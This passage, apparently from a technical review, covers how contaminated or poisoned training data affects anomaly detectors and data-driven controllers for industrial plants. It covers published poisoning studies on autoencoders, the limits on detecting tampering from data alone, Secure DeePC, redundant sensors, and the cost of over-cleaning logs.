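Ozbek and colleagues attribute the large losses to the detectors' reliance on local neighbourhoods, distances and angles. In KNN, the simplest example, a new attack row gets a low score once the training data contains five similar rows, however many normal rows there are. Five rows would be 0.01% of the 50,000 rows KNN was trained on.

The four stable detectors compare a row with the bulk of the training data, so the share of attack rows matters more. In HBOS, if 1% of the training rows are attacks and they all share an unusual valve position, the histogram bar for that position rises from zero to 1%, which is still low. Each tree in the isolation forest uses a sample of 256 rows, and only two or three of them would be attack rows. Even with a 10% budget, a tree has about 23 attack rows and 233 normal ones, and rows in the larger group generally take more splits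 to isolate.

PCA keeps the combinations of variables that vary most. When every variable runs from 0 to 1, a pump that is on half the time has a variance of 0.25. If an attack moves a variable from one end of its range to the other in 1% of the rows, it adds only about 0.01 to that variable's variance. PCA will probably leave this out, so it will still reconstruct the attack rows poorly.

Autoencoders can learn more complicated patterns, including those of an attack. *Selective Denoising Diffusion Model for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) warns that this flexibility can let a reconstruction model rebuild anomalies accurately, and acknowledges that its own detector has the same weakness. The usual training loss adds to the problem because it squares the errors. A row with ten times the normal error counts a hundred times as much, which pushes the model to fit that row. *Benchmarking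 Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) trained a reconstruction model on two datasets with and without their labelled anomalies. Including the anomalies made detection worse on both, and other losses then seemed to work better than squared error.

### The same attacks in training and testing

The benchmark probably exaggerates the losses of the neighbour-based detectors. Ozbek and colleagues split the rows at random into training, validation and test sets for every detector except the LSTM autoencoder. They acknowledge that consecutive seconds of one attack can therefore end up in different sets.

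At the 1% budget, the injected rows are about one in 20 of the attack seconds in the data. A test row from a long attack is then, on average, about ten seconds from the nearest injected row of the same attack. The neighbour-based detectors used a random subsample of the training data. If that subsample came from the contaminated set, the nearest injected row would be about a minute away and the fifth-nearest less than five minutes away. Readings often change little in that time, particularly if the attacker holds a sensor at one value.

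This resembles a plant that suffers exactly the same attack twice. It gives little information about a plant that has one forgotten attack in its archive and later suffers a different one. A better test would inject some of the attacks into the training data and test on the others. The random split probably raises the clean scores too, because most normal test rows were recorded within a few seconds of a training row.

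The LSTM autoencoder is trained and tested on separate periods, but the rows injected into its training data come from the other detectors' training set. That set covers the whole attack recording, so some injected seconds may belong to the attacks it is tested on. Its windows also join injected seconds that were not consecutive in the plant, whereas an attack left in the training data by mistake would be an unbroken sequence. The fall to 0.440 is therefore hard to generalise to a real archive.

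### Other limits of the benchmark

The "clean" training data may already contain the effects of attacks. The study says the rows for the pointwise detectors were pooled from SWaT's normal and attack files, but the total of 449,919 rows is about the size of the attack file alone. If they all came from that file, the normal rows include periods when the plant was still recovering from an attack.

The stable detectors may also be less useful than their F1 scores suggest. After training on clean data, they caught 58% to 71% of the attack rows, but these could come mainly from SWaT's one very long attack, which makes up about two thirds of all attack rows. Separate results for each attack would show how well they detect the others.

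Using labelled attacks to choose thresholds helped all the detectors. Operators of a plant with no known attacks would have to set the threshold from the training scores. Unlabelled attack rows would raise that threshold, as the recovery samples did in the earlier ten-minute attack example. PCA and the isolation forest could then miss a repeat of the attack too.

The feature-noise test was very mild. The noise had a standard deviation 0.15 times that of each variable, which increases the spread of the altered readings by only about 1%. If a tank's level has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the added error is typically 1.5 centimetres and changes at random from row to row. A gauge that drifts by 10 centimetres or sticks for a day creates a lasting pattern that a detector can learn as normal. The test provides almost no evidence about such faults, and Ozbek and colleagues also warn against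 applying it to biased or persistent errors.

Tuning was also uneven. The two neural detectors went through 426 and 216 configurations, and the final choice depended partly on how well they withstood 10% similarity-targeted injection. Most of the others ran with default or near-default settings. The extra tuning did not make the neural detectors robust, since they still lost 0.302 and 0.442 under random injection.

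### Evidence from other datasets

Nearest-neighbour methods can tolerate contaminated training data. *COMET* (2026) presents a detector that averages the distances to several nearest neighbours. It remained robust on four of five datasets when synthetic anomalies were added to 5%, 10% or 25% of the training steps. These anomalies were brief and varied and did not come from the test data, whereas the rows injected in the SWaT benchmark came from attacks in the test set. The results suggest that the similarity between an attack left in the training data and a later one may matter more than the contamination fraction, though the detectors and datasets also differ.

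Some public benchmarks have natural anomalies in their training data. *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026) reports them in 122 of 259 files in a Yahoo collection. In another benchmark, TODS, about 74% of training windows contain an anomaly, but most of the data may still be normal, since a few scattered points can affect most windows. The paper's detector performed well on both collections, so a detector trained on data with natural anomalies can still be useful.

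### Detectors that keep learning

Engineers often retrain detectors on recent data because equipment ages and operating conditions change. An attacker who controls a sensor can use the retraining to shift what the detector accepts as normal. If engineers retrain only on data that raised no alarm, the attacker has to keep each false reading below the current alarm threshold, as in a stealthy attack.

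Take a very simple detector that learns the average level of a tank, 80 centimetres, and raises an alarm if a reading differs from it by more than 5. Each week it learns a new average from that week's data. The attacker makes a fraction f of the readings exactly 5 centimetres higher than the current average, and the rest correctly show 80. Over many weeks, the learned average approaches

80 + 5f/(1 − f).

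With f = 10%, the average never exceeds 80.6. To hide a false reading of 100, the attacker has to raise the average to 95, which requires more than three false readings for every correct one. At that average, correct readings of 80 would set off alarms. A neural network can avoid these alarms by learning both levels as normal, but the attacker still has to find false readings that move the network toward accepting 100 without raising an alarm.

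### Conflicting results on poisoning an autoencoder

In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried to poison a retrained autoencoder so that it would accept attacks from SWaT. Their attacker knew everything about the detector and could falsify a sensor, but the controller and the detector always received the same false reading.

They used two methods to generate the poison. Interpolation moves the false signal from normal towards the planned attack in the largest steps that raise no alarm. Back-gradient optimisation works backwards through the training process to calculate which changes to the poison would reduce the detector's error on the planned attack.

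Both failed on most of the ten relevant SWaT attacks, even after the researchers shrank the attacks to 25% of the sensor's normal range. Four attacks went undetected at 35% to 55% of the range, and one of these needed no poison because its error was already below the threshold. Adding two related sensors to the model prevented poisoning even at 25% for three of the four, and halving the threshold did the same for the attack that had needed no poison. The researchers concluded that the detector resisted poisoning for all ten attacks.

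Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, reported nearly the opposite. They used seven of the same ten attacks and tested windows of 2, 10, 20 and 30 time steps. Interpolation hid all seven attacks with the shortest window and six with each longer window. Back-gradient optimisation hid between four and six. Overall, poisoning succeeded in 45 of 56 combinations of attack, method and window length.

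| | 2020 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the attacks | Recorded attacks, reduced in size | Simulated changes to clean recordings |
| Size of the attack, as a share of the normal range | 25–55% | 83–100% |
| Signals in the model | 2, then 4 in follow-up tests | 3 or 4 |
| Data for initial training | A recent stretch ten times as long as the attack | The entire normal training set |
| Mean squared error at which training stopped | 0.01 | 0.001 |
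| Alarm threshold | 0.2, or 0.1 in one follow-up test | 0.2, or 0.1 for three attacks |

The size of the attacks can't explain the difference, since the later study hid larger ones. Its simulated attacks may have been easier to hide because it altered only the level in a clean log, leaving the other columns as recorded from a plant that had never received the false reading. In a recorded attack, the controller reacts to the false level, so pumps, valves and flows change too. The changes in training may also have mattered. The 2021 study doesn't cite the 2020 one, and neither tests these differences separately, so the cause remains uncertain.

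Even in the 2021 study, poisoning a detector trained on artificial signals often took several times as much false data as there was original training data. Longer windows and lower thresholds generally increased the amount needed. On SWaT, the threshold could drop from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Running two detectors with different window lengths also made poisoning harder. To hide one artificial attack, the attacker needed eight poisoning samples against the first detector, five against the second and 62 against both together.

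### Poisoning a plant that reacts

*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant whose controllers react to false readings. Four to eleven poisoning samples were enough to hide each of four attacks that shut the plant down. In three cases the poisoned detector raised no alarms, and in the fourth it raised them only just before the shutdown.

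In that fourth case, the attacker made the flow out of one vessel look too high for almost three hours. The controller closed a valve to reduce the flow, and liquid built up in the vessel. After the tampering ended, the controller received the true, low flow reading and opened the valve. The liquid rushed into the next vessel, which overfilled and triggered the shutdown.

This is better evidence than results from changing columns in a fixed log, but the attacker had unusual advantages. The poison could shut the plant down too early, so Kravchik and colleagues trained one model to predict the plant's response and another to predict shutdowns. The shutdown models used 518 to 19,537 simulated cases per attack. An attacker could hardly run that many trials on a working plant, though an accurate simulator might be a substitute.

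They also tested attackers who knew less about the detector. Poison designed for one training algorithm often worked against a detector trained with another. The paper gives success rates of 40% and 28% for two alternatives, but its detailed results show 13 and 9 successes out of the 16 cases where the original poisoning worked, or 81% and 56%. The lower percentages apparently divide by 32 because they count each original success twice. Poison designed for an autoencoder failed to hide the attack from a convolutional network in all 70 tests, although it reduced that network's error on the attack.

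The 2020 claim that these detectors resist poisoning was too broad, because later experiments showed that an attacker with detailed knowledge can poison a small autoencoder in simulation. Those experiments did not include a test on a working plant.

### Later work on contaminated training data

Ozbek and colleagues still cite the 2021 and 2022 papers on retrained detectors as the main work on the subject. Their own benchmark adds a different way to cause the same harm. Retraining can exclude data that raised an alarm, so the attacker has to approach the target gradually. An archive assembled for a new detector may have no such filter, so a complete attack can enter it through a missing label, even if the attacker knows nothing about the detector.

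Other recent work tries to train useful detectors despite the bad data. *RoCA* (2025) describes three approaches. One allows some training rows to fall outside the boundary of normal behaviour. Another trains a first model, removes the rows that fit it badly and trains again. The third uses suspicious rows as examples of anomalies. *CLEANet* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) instead weights each training row to reduce the influence of suspected contamination.

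An attack left in the training data by mistake can help a detector if the suspicious rows are used as examples of anomalies. *IMPACT* estimates each row's influence on the model to find suspected anomalies, then relabels them. On two datasets, its detector improved as contamination increased, presumably because it had more anomalies to learn from.

All of these methods need some way to tell attack rows from normal ones. A long attack may supply enough rows for the first model to fit it well, and removing badly fitting rows will then leave the attack in the training data. The same step may remove the data from a plant's few start-ups, so the retrained detector would raise alarms the next time the plant starts.

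## What can be recognised from the data alone

Cleaning a training set requires telling false rows from true ones, and the data alone are sometimes not enough to do this. Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, consider a plant with unknown equations and an attacker who can change some of its stored measurements in any way. They prove that an untampered dataset from one plant can be identical to a tampered dataset from another, so no test on the dataset alone can certify that it is clean.

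### Two plants with the same log

Suppose a tank's temperature above its surroundings follows xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + uₜ, where u is the heater input. Its sensor has a gain of 2, so it reports 2 units for each degree, and someone halves every stored reading. A second tank is the same except that its sensor has a gain of 1 and nobody alters its stored readings.

| Minute | Heater input | True temperature | Reading, gain of 2 | Same reading after halving | Honest reading, gain of 1 |
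|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 7 | 7 |

The last two columns would match for any inputs and any length of log, so any test that accepts the untampered log must also accept the tampered one.

The difference matters once a controller uses the live sensor. If the stored readings of the unstable plant from the earlier example, xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ, are halved in the same way, the controller u = −1.2y appears from the log to remove any deviation in one step. But the live sensor still reports 2x, so the command is −2.4x. The next deviation is then −1.2x, so deviations grow by 20% at every step.

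An unintended gain fault creates the same ambiguity. A sensor that has lost half its sensitivity produces the same log as a healthy sensor with half the gain. The live readings have the same scale as the training data until a technician replaces the sensor.

### What the proof assumes

The result depends on these premises:

- The plant is linear and has no noise. Nobody knows its equations or how its sensor readings depend on its state.
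- The recorded inputs are in protected storage, but the record of at least one sensor is not. The operator knows which records are protected.
- The attacker knows the plant and all the data, and can change the unprotected records by any amount at any time step.

The proof uses a more general version of the halving trick. Suppose a pressure sensor also responds to temperature, so that it reads p + αT. If an attacker subtracts αT from the stored readings, the result is p, the same as the unaltered log of a sensor that responds only to pressure. Knowing that the attacker changed only one record doesn't help, and neither do extra sensors, because nobody knows how their readings should be related.

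Shinohara and colleagues concede that an attacker who knows everything is unrealistic. But halving a column requires no knowledge of the plant.

The theorem still allows some attacks to fail. An engineer will notice a logged level of 40 metres in a two-metre tank, but only because they know the tank's height, which isn't in the dataset.

### Guarantees and safety limits

Suppose a plant has a protected temperature record and an unprotected pressure record. Any model that fits the temperatures also fits the full dataset, because tampering could explain every difference between the pressures it predicts and the stored ones. The pressure record therefore rules out no models and can't improve a worst-case guarantee. An engineer who thinks tampering is unlikely may still get a better controller on average by using both records.

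The other limit concerns safety. If the pressure must stay below 10 bar, no design based only on this dataset can guarantee that it will, because the data are also consistent with plants in which the pressure goes above 10. This doesn't mean the real plant will exceed the limit. Shinohara and colleagues conclude that operators should protect the record of every quantity that has a hard safety limit, for example with encryption, authentication and better physical security.

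### Secure DeePC

Their remedy, Secure DeePC, uses protected records and clean live measurements. It builds on data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), a form of direct data-driven control. At each step, DeePC looks for a weighted sum of recorded stretches that begins like the latest measurements and continues within the plant's limits at the lowest cost. It applies the first inputs of that continuation and then searches again. Secure DeePC adds a way to repair the records:

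1. Control the plant using only the protected records, and add a small random signal to the inputs.
2. Once the live inputs have varied enough, fit a formula that calculates each unprotected measurement from recent inputs and protected measurements.
3. Apply this formula to the old protected records to recalculate the unprotected ones. Any difference from the stored values is the attack.
4. Switch to ordinary DeePC with the repaired dataset and all the limits.

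If someone had halved a stored record, the second step would learn the right gain from the live sensor, and the third would produce values twice as large as the stored ones. The method requires that the protected sensors reveal the plant's whole state and that the live sensor is correct. If the sensor had a gain fault when it recorded the archive and still has it, the recalculated values will match the false stored values.

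The simulation used a cart that balances a pendulum. The dataset had 120 samples of the cart's position, the pendulum's angle and the cart's speed, and only the speed record was unprotected. The attack subtracted the position from the stored speed. In 20 trials with different starting positions, the results were:

| Controller | Result |
|---|---|
| Regularised DeePC, a standard version for noisy data, with all the records | Diverged in every trial |
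| DeePC with the protected records only | Followed its targets but broke the speed limit |
| Secure DeePC | Broke the speed limit slightly at first, then kept to all the limits |

The simulation had no noise, which made the repair much easier. The random signal was at most 0.0001 newtons, while the controller could apply up to 5 newtons. On a real cart, sensor noise would probably hide the effect of such a small signal. The paper states that exact recovery is generally impossible with noise and leaves that case for future work.

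The repaired archive may also be less valuable than it looks in this example. Secure DeePC needs up to 39 live steps to learn its formula. DeePC could run without any archive after 67 steps of varied, clean live data, by the usual count for a noise-free plant of this size. At 0.1 seconds per step, the archive saves about three seconds. The saving could be larger for a noisy plant, which needs much longer records.

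### Faults that nobody designed

Most faults, such as a loose wire, are accidental, so their errors aren't designed to imitate a different plant. Spikes, gaps and flat lines are often easy to spot. The theorem therefore limits what a test can guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often a good test will fail.

It is harder to say how well the existing tests work on ordinary faults. Teh and colleagues found that about 40% of the papers on detecting sensor errors used principal component analysis or neural networks, but concluded that published methods can't be compared directly because researchers evaluate them differently and often use private data.

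A gain fault that starts partway through the log is easier to find than one present from the first day, because the sensor's relation to the other columns changes. But a change in the plant or its surroundings, such as the cold room in the heated-tank example, could also change that relation.

Finding a false reading doesn't establish its cause. Zhang, Keliris and colleagues (2021) point out that replay attacks and sensor bias faults both enter between the sensor and the controller, which makes them hard to tell apart.

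### Known physics

There is less ambiguity when an engineer knows how some of the columns must be related. In the cart simulation, anyone who knew that the third column was the speed could have found the attack without Secure DeePC. When the cart stood still one metre from the centre, the tampered record would show a speed of −1 metre per second while the position stayed the same.

A mass balance can likewise show that a log contains an error but not which column is wrong, as in the earlier example of a stealthy attack on a tank. But if readings from the same flow meters also fit the balances of neighbouring tanks, the level record is the most likely to be wrong.

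Siang and colleagues recommend checking mass and energy balances before modelling. For a more systematic check, they suggest data reconciliation, which corrects all the measurements by the smallest amounts that make the balances close. A measurement that needs an implausibly large correction is probably wrong.

A full model of the plant and known limits on the noise make it possible to prove some readings false. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) calculates the set of all states the plant could be in and checks whether each sensor's reading fits that set. Suppose the model puts a tank's level between 78 and 82 centimetres, and a gauge is accurate to within 1 centimetre. A reading of 85 must be false, because it implies a level of at least 84. A reading of 82.5 would pass the check even if someone had raised it by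 2, because it implies a level that could be as low as 81.5. The paper derives an attack size above which the check always detects the attack, but the check may miss smaller attacks.

### Redundant sensors

If two gauges measuring the same level are each accurate to within 1 centimetre and read 80 and 85 centimetres, at least one is wrong, but the readings don't show which. Park, Ivanov and colleagues, in *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults*, use such disagreements to separate brief faults from lasting ones. They allow each sensor a limited number of wrong readings within a window of time. If two sensors may each be wrong once in ten readings, three disagreements in ten readings show that at least one has exceeded its limit.

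The method avoids treating every loss of satellite signal in a tunnel as an attack. But it classes a permanent fault as an attack, and it leaves attacks that imitate brief faults for later work. The test data came from a real unmanned ground vehicle.

If the system's model is known, there are exact conditions for identifying false sensors. According to *A Moving Target Approach for Identifying Malicious Sensors in Control Systems* (2016), every attack on q sensors can be identified only if the system is "2q sparse observable", meaning that the whole state can still be determined after any 2q sensors are removed. If each sensor is enough to determine the whole state by itself, identifying one false sensor takes three sensors and identifying two takes five. *From Control System Security Indices to Attack Identifiability* (2016) gives a related rule for attacks on a particular signal. If an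 attacker needs at least α channels to hide such an attack, the operator can identify it when the attacker controls fewer than α/2.

Redundancy can also limit the harm from undetected attacks. In *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (2018), an attack escapes detection only if its effect is about as small as that of measurement noise, so the error in the estimated state stays small.

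These guarantees require a known relation between the sensors. Three thermometers in one well-mixed tank should agree, so if one reads half as much as the other two, an engineer can reject its reading. If nobody knows where the thermometers are, the low reading could be a correct measurement from a cooler part of the plant.

### A clean stretch of data

A dataset can be enough to reveal an attack if the attacker did not alter part of it. *Detection and Identification of Sensor Attacks Using Partially Attack-Free Data* (Shinohara, Johansson and Sandberg, 2025) assumes that the log contains one unbroken attack-free stretch at an unknown position. The rest may contain false readings from every sensor.

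Their test cuts the log into short overlapping windows of q steps and counts how many independent patterns a group of windows contains. In a clean linear plant with m inputs and n state variables, the count is mq + n. When a group first includes a tampered reading at the edge of the clean stretch, the count rises by one. With p sensors, the clean stretch must last at least

(m + p + 1)q − 1 steps, where q is at least n + 1.

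For a plant like the cart, with one input, three sensors and four state variables, this is 24 steps. With 10 inputs, 50 sensors and 20 state variables, it is 1,280 steps, or about 21 minutes at one sample a second.

The test requires inputs that include a small random signal and plant equations that stay the same throughout. It also assumes that the equations contain no noise. Noise in a real log would add patterns, so an engineer would have to decide how strong a pattern must be to count. A constant number of patterns doesn't prove that the log is clean, because the clean stretch may be too short or absent. If a sensor's gain changes from 2 to 1 halfway through, the test can identify the sensor but not which gain is right.

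Other methods assume a limit on how often attacks happen. Kim and Lavaei (2025), in *Bridging Batch and Streaming Estimations to System Identification under Adversarial Attacks*, allow attacks at just under half of all time steps, even when the sensors reveal only part of the plant's state. Their earlier method for such plants required a much lower attack rate. Some error remains in the new estimate, but it shrinks rapidly as attacks become rarer. *Defense Filters for Robust Learning of Partially Observed Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the same limit of one half, but also assumes that the engineer knows how the sensor readings relate to the state. That knowledge makes it possible to pick out the clean data before fitting the model.

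Park, Weimer and Lee (2017), in *Resilient Linear Classification*, instead assume that an attacker can alter only a limited number of training examples in each class. They prove that their classifier withstands more tampering than standard linear ones. All these assumptions can be reasonable, but the dataset alone can't confirm them.

### Reference sets, provenance and second labels

A vetted reference set can show whether a logged value is correct when a much larger archive can't. If a technician measures 40 °C with a recently calibrated thermometer while the log shows 20 °C, the logged value is wrong. Distinguishing a gain error from a bias requires a second comparison at a different temperature. These comparisons reveal little about readings from before the last repair. Weighting training data by their similarity to a reference set, as in weighted behavioural cloning, has the same limit,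 because the reference set may not include every operating condition.

Provenance records show where the values came from and who changed them. If the data historian computes a digital fingerprint of each day's data and stores it elsewhere, the data will no longer match that fingerprint if someone later halves a column. A maintenance record may show that a technician replaced the sensor on the day its gain changed. Siang and colleagues also recommend control logic diagrams, which could show that the halving was an intended calculation and not an error.

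Provenance doesn't guarantee that a reading is true, because the fingerprint of a biased measurement is still valid. Park, Weimer and Lee similarly note that encryption and authentication don't stop an attacker from sending false GPS signals to a receiver that works correctly.

A second annotator can provide independent evidence of labelling errors. Suppose two people each mark 90 pedestrians in the same images, and 81 pedestrians are in both sets. If they miss pedestrians independently, the total is about 90 × 90/81, or 100. Together they have found 99, so only about one is missing from both sets. But the counts would be the same if the images also contained 20 distant pedestrians whom neither person could see. A lidar scan might reveal them, though a third person looking at the same images probably wouldn't see them. Similarly, two engineers who label a plant's faults from the same incomplete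 alarm log will tend to make the same mistakes.

### The cost of removing good data

Without such evidence, engineers often delete whatever looks suspicious, which can be worthwhile. *Robust Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics via Least Trimmed Squares* (2026) studies a method that builds an equation for a plant from a list of possible terms. False readings can make the method add terms that don't belong, and simulations of the resulting equation may diverge. The paper's remedy is to remove the suspect samples before choosing the terms.

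The harm done by a cleaning rule depends on how many good rows it removes. Suppose 0.5% of the rows in a log of 100,000 are faulty, and the rule removes 95% of them along with 2% of the good rows. It then removes 475 faulty rows and 1,990 good ones, so only about 19% of the removed rows are faulty. For half of them to be faulty, the rule would have to remove only about 0.5% of the good rows. If only 0.01% of the rows were faulty, as at the SensorScope weather stations, the same rule would remove about 2,000 good rows and nine or ten faulty ones.

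Losing 2% of the good rows at random would do little harm, and in this example removing the flagged rows reduces the faulty share of the log from 0.5% to less than 0.03%. But false alarms tend to cluster where the plant changes quickly. The table is based on the assumption that 3,000 of the good rows come from rapid transients, such as start-ups and changes of set point, and that about three quarters of the false alarms occur in those rows.

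| Kind of row | Before cleaning | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 500 | 475 | 95% |
| Good, steady operation | 96,500 | 490 | 0.5% |
| Good, rapid transients | 3,000 | 1,500 | 50% |

The overall false alarm rate is still 2%, but the log has lost half of its transients. Siang and colleagues stress that a dynamic model needs transient data. For system identification, they recommend removing long stretches of steady operation, which contribute no useful information about the dynamics. A careless cleaning rule keeps most of these stretches and removes many transients instead.

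Data cleaning may delete the most informative rows first. Suppose a tank is 10 °C below a new steady temperature, and the gap shrinks by a fifth every minute. From minute 0 to minute 5, the gap is 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1, 4.1 and 3.3 °C. A rule that deletes any reading more than 1 °C from the one before removes the readings for minutes 1 to 4. This breaks the first five pairs of consecutive readings, which have 89% of the weight in a least-squares fit because each pair is weighted by the square of its starting gap. If the plant makes one such change a day and logs once a minute, the rule deletes less than 0.3% of the rows.

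In a linear, noise-free tank, the remaining readings would still give the right answer. With noise, the estimate becomes much less precise. Any effect that dies out within five minutes, such as a brief overshoot, disappears from the data.

Driving data can lose rare events in the same way. A filter that treats braking harder than 5 m/s² as a tracking error would remove many of the false accelerations in the NGSIM recordings. It would also remove real emergency stops, which can exceed 8 m/s² on a dry road, so a model trained on the filtered data would have no examples of the hardest braking.

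How often this happens in practice is uncertain. The 50% loss in the table is an assumption, and direct measurements of such losses in process or driving logs are hard to find. The closest work is *Data cleaning and knowledge discovery in process data*, a thesis that treats "over-cleaning" as a problem in its own right. It tests three cleaning procedures on industrial data and sets their strictness by how well a fitted model performs. It also develops an outlier test for dynamic systems, because normal process changes can hide real outliers. The thesis gives evidence that over-cleaning is a real problem but doesn't estimate how many good transients plants delete.

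Tuning the cleaning rule by model performance can mislead if the same rule also cleans the test data, because stricter cleaning can make the model look better just by removing the difficult rows. The test data should therefore include transients that someone has checked by other means.

Replacing suspicious values doesn't avoid the loss. *Data Cleaning of Data Streams* (2025) describes replacing an outlier with the mean, the median or the nearest value that the test would accept. In the tank example, the last option would turn a rapid rise into a slower one that never happened. The same paper warns that deleting outliers can change the distribution of the data, and that in equipment monitoring the analyst may be looking for those outliers. Hrankowsky, Alford and Rhinehart (2018) also warn that improper filtering in industrial automation can hide real problems.

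It is safer to find the transients first and judge them separately. Siang and colleagues describe a simple test for this, the R-statistic, which is the ratio of two estimates of a signal's variance. It is close to 1 in steady operation and moves away from 1 when the plant is changing. Engineers can then apply an automatic rule to the steady rows and check the flagged transients against mass balances, a second sensor or the maintenance log.

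Analysts can mark suspicious rows without deleting them, then fit the model with and without those rows. If the two models are nearly the same, keeping or removing the rows hardly matters for that model. If they differ, the flagged rows are worth checking by hand.
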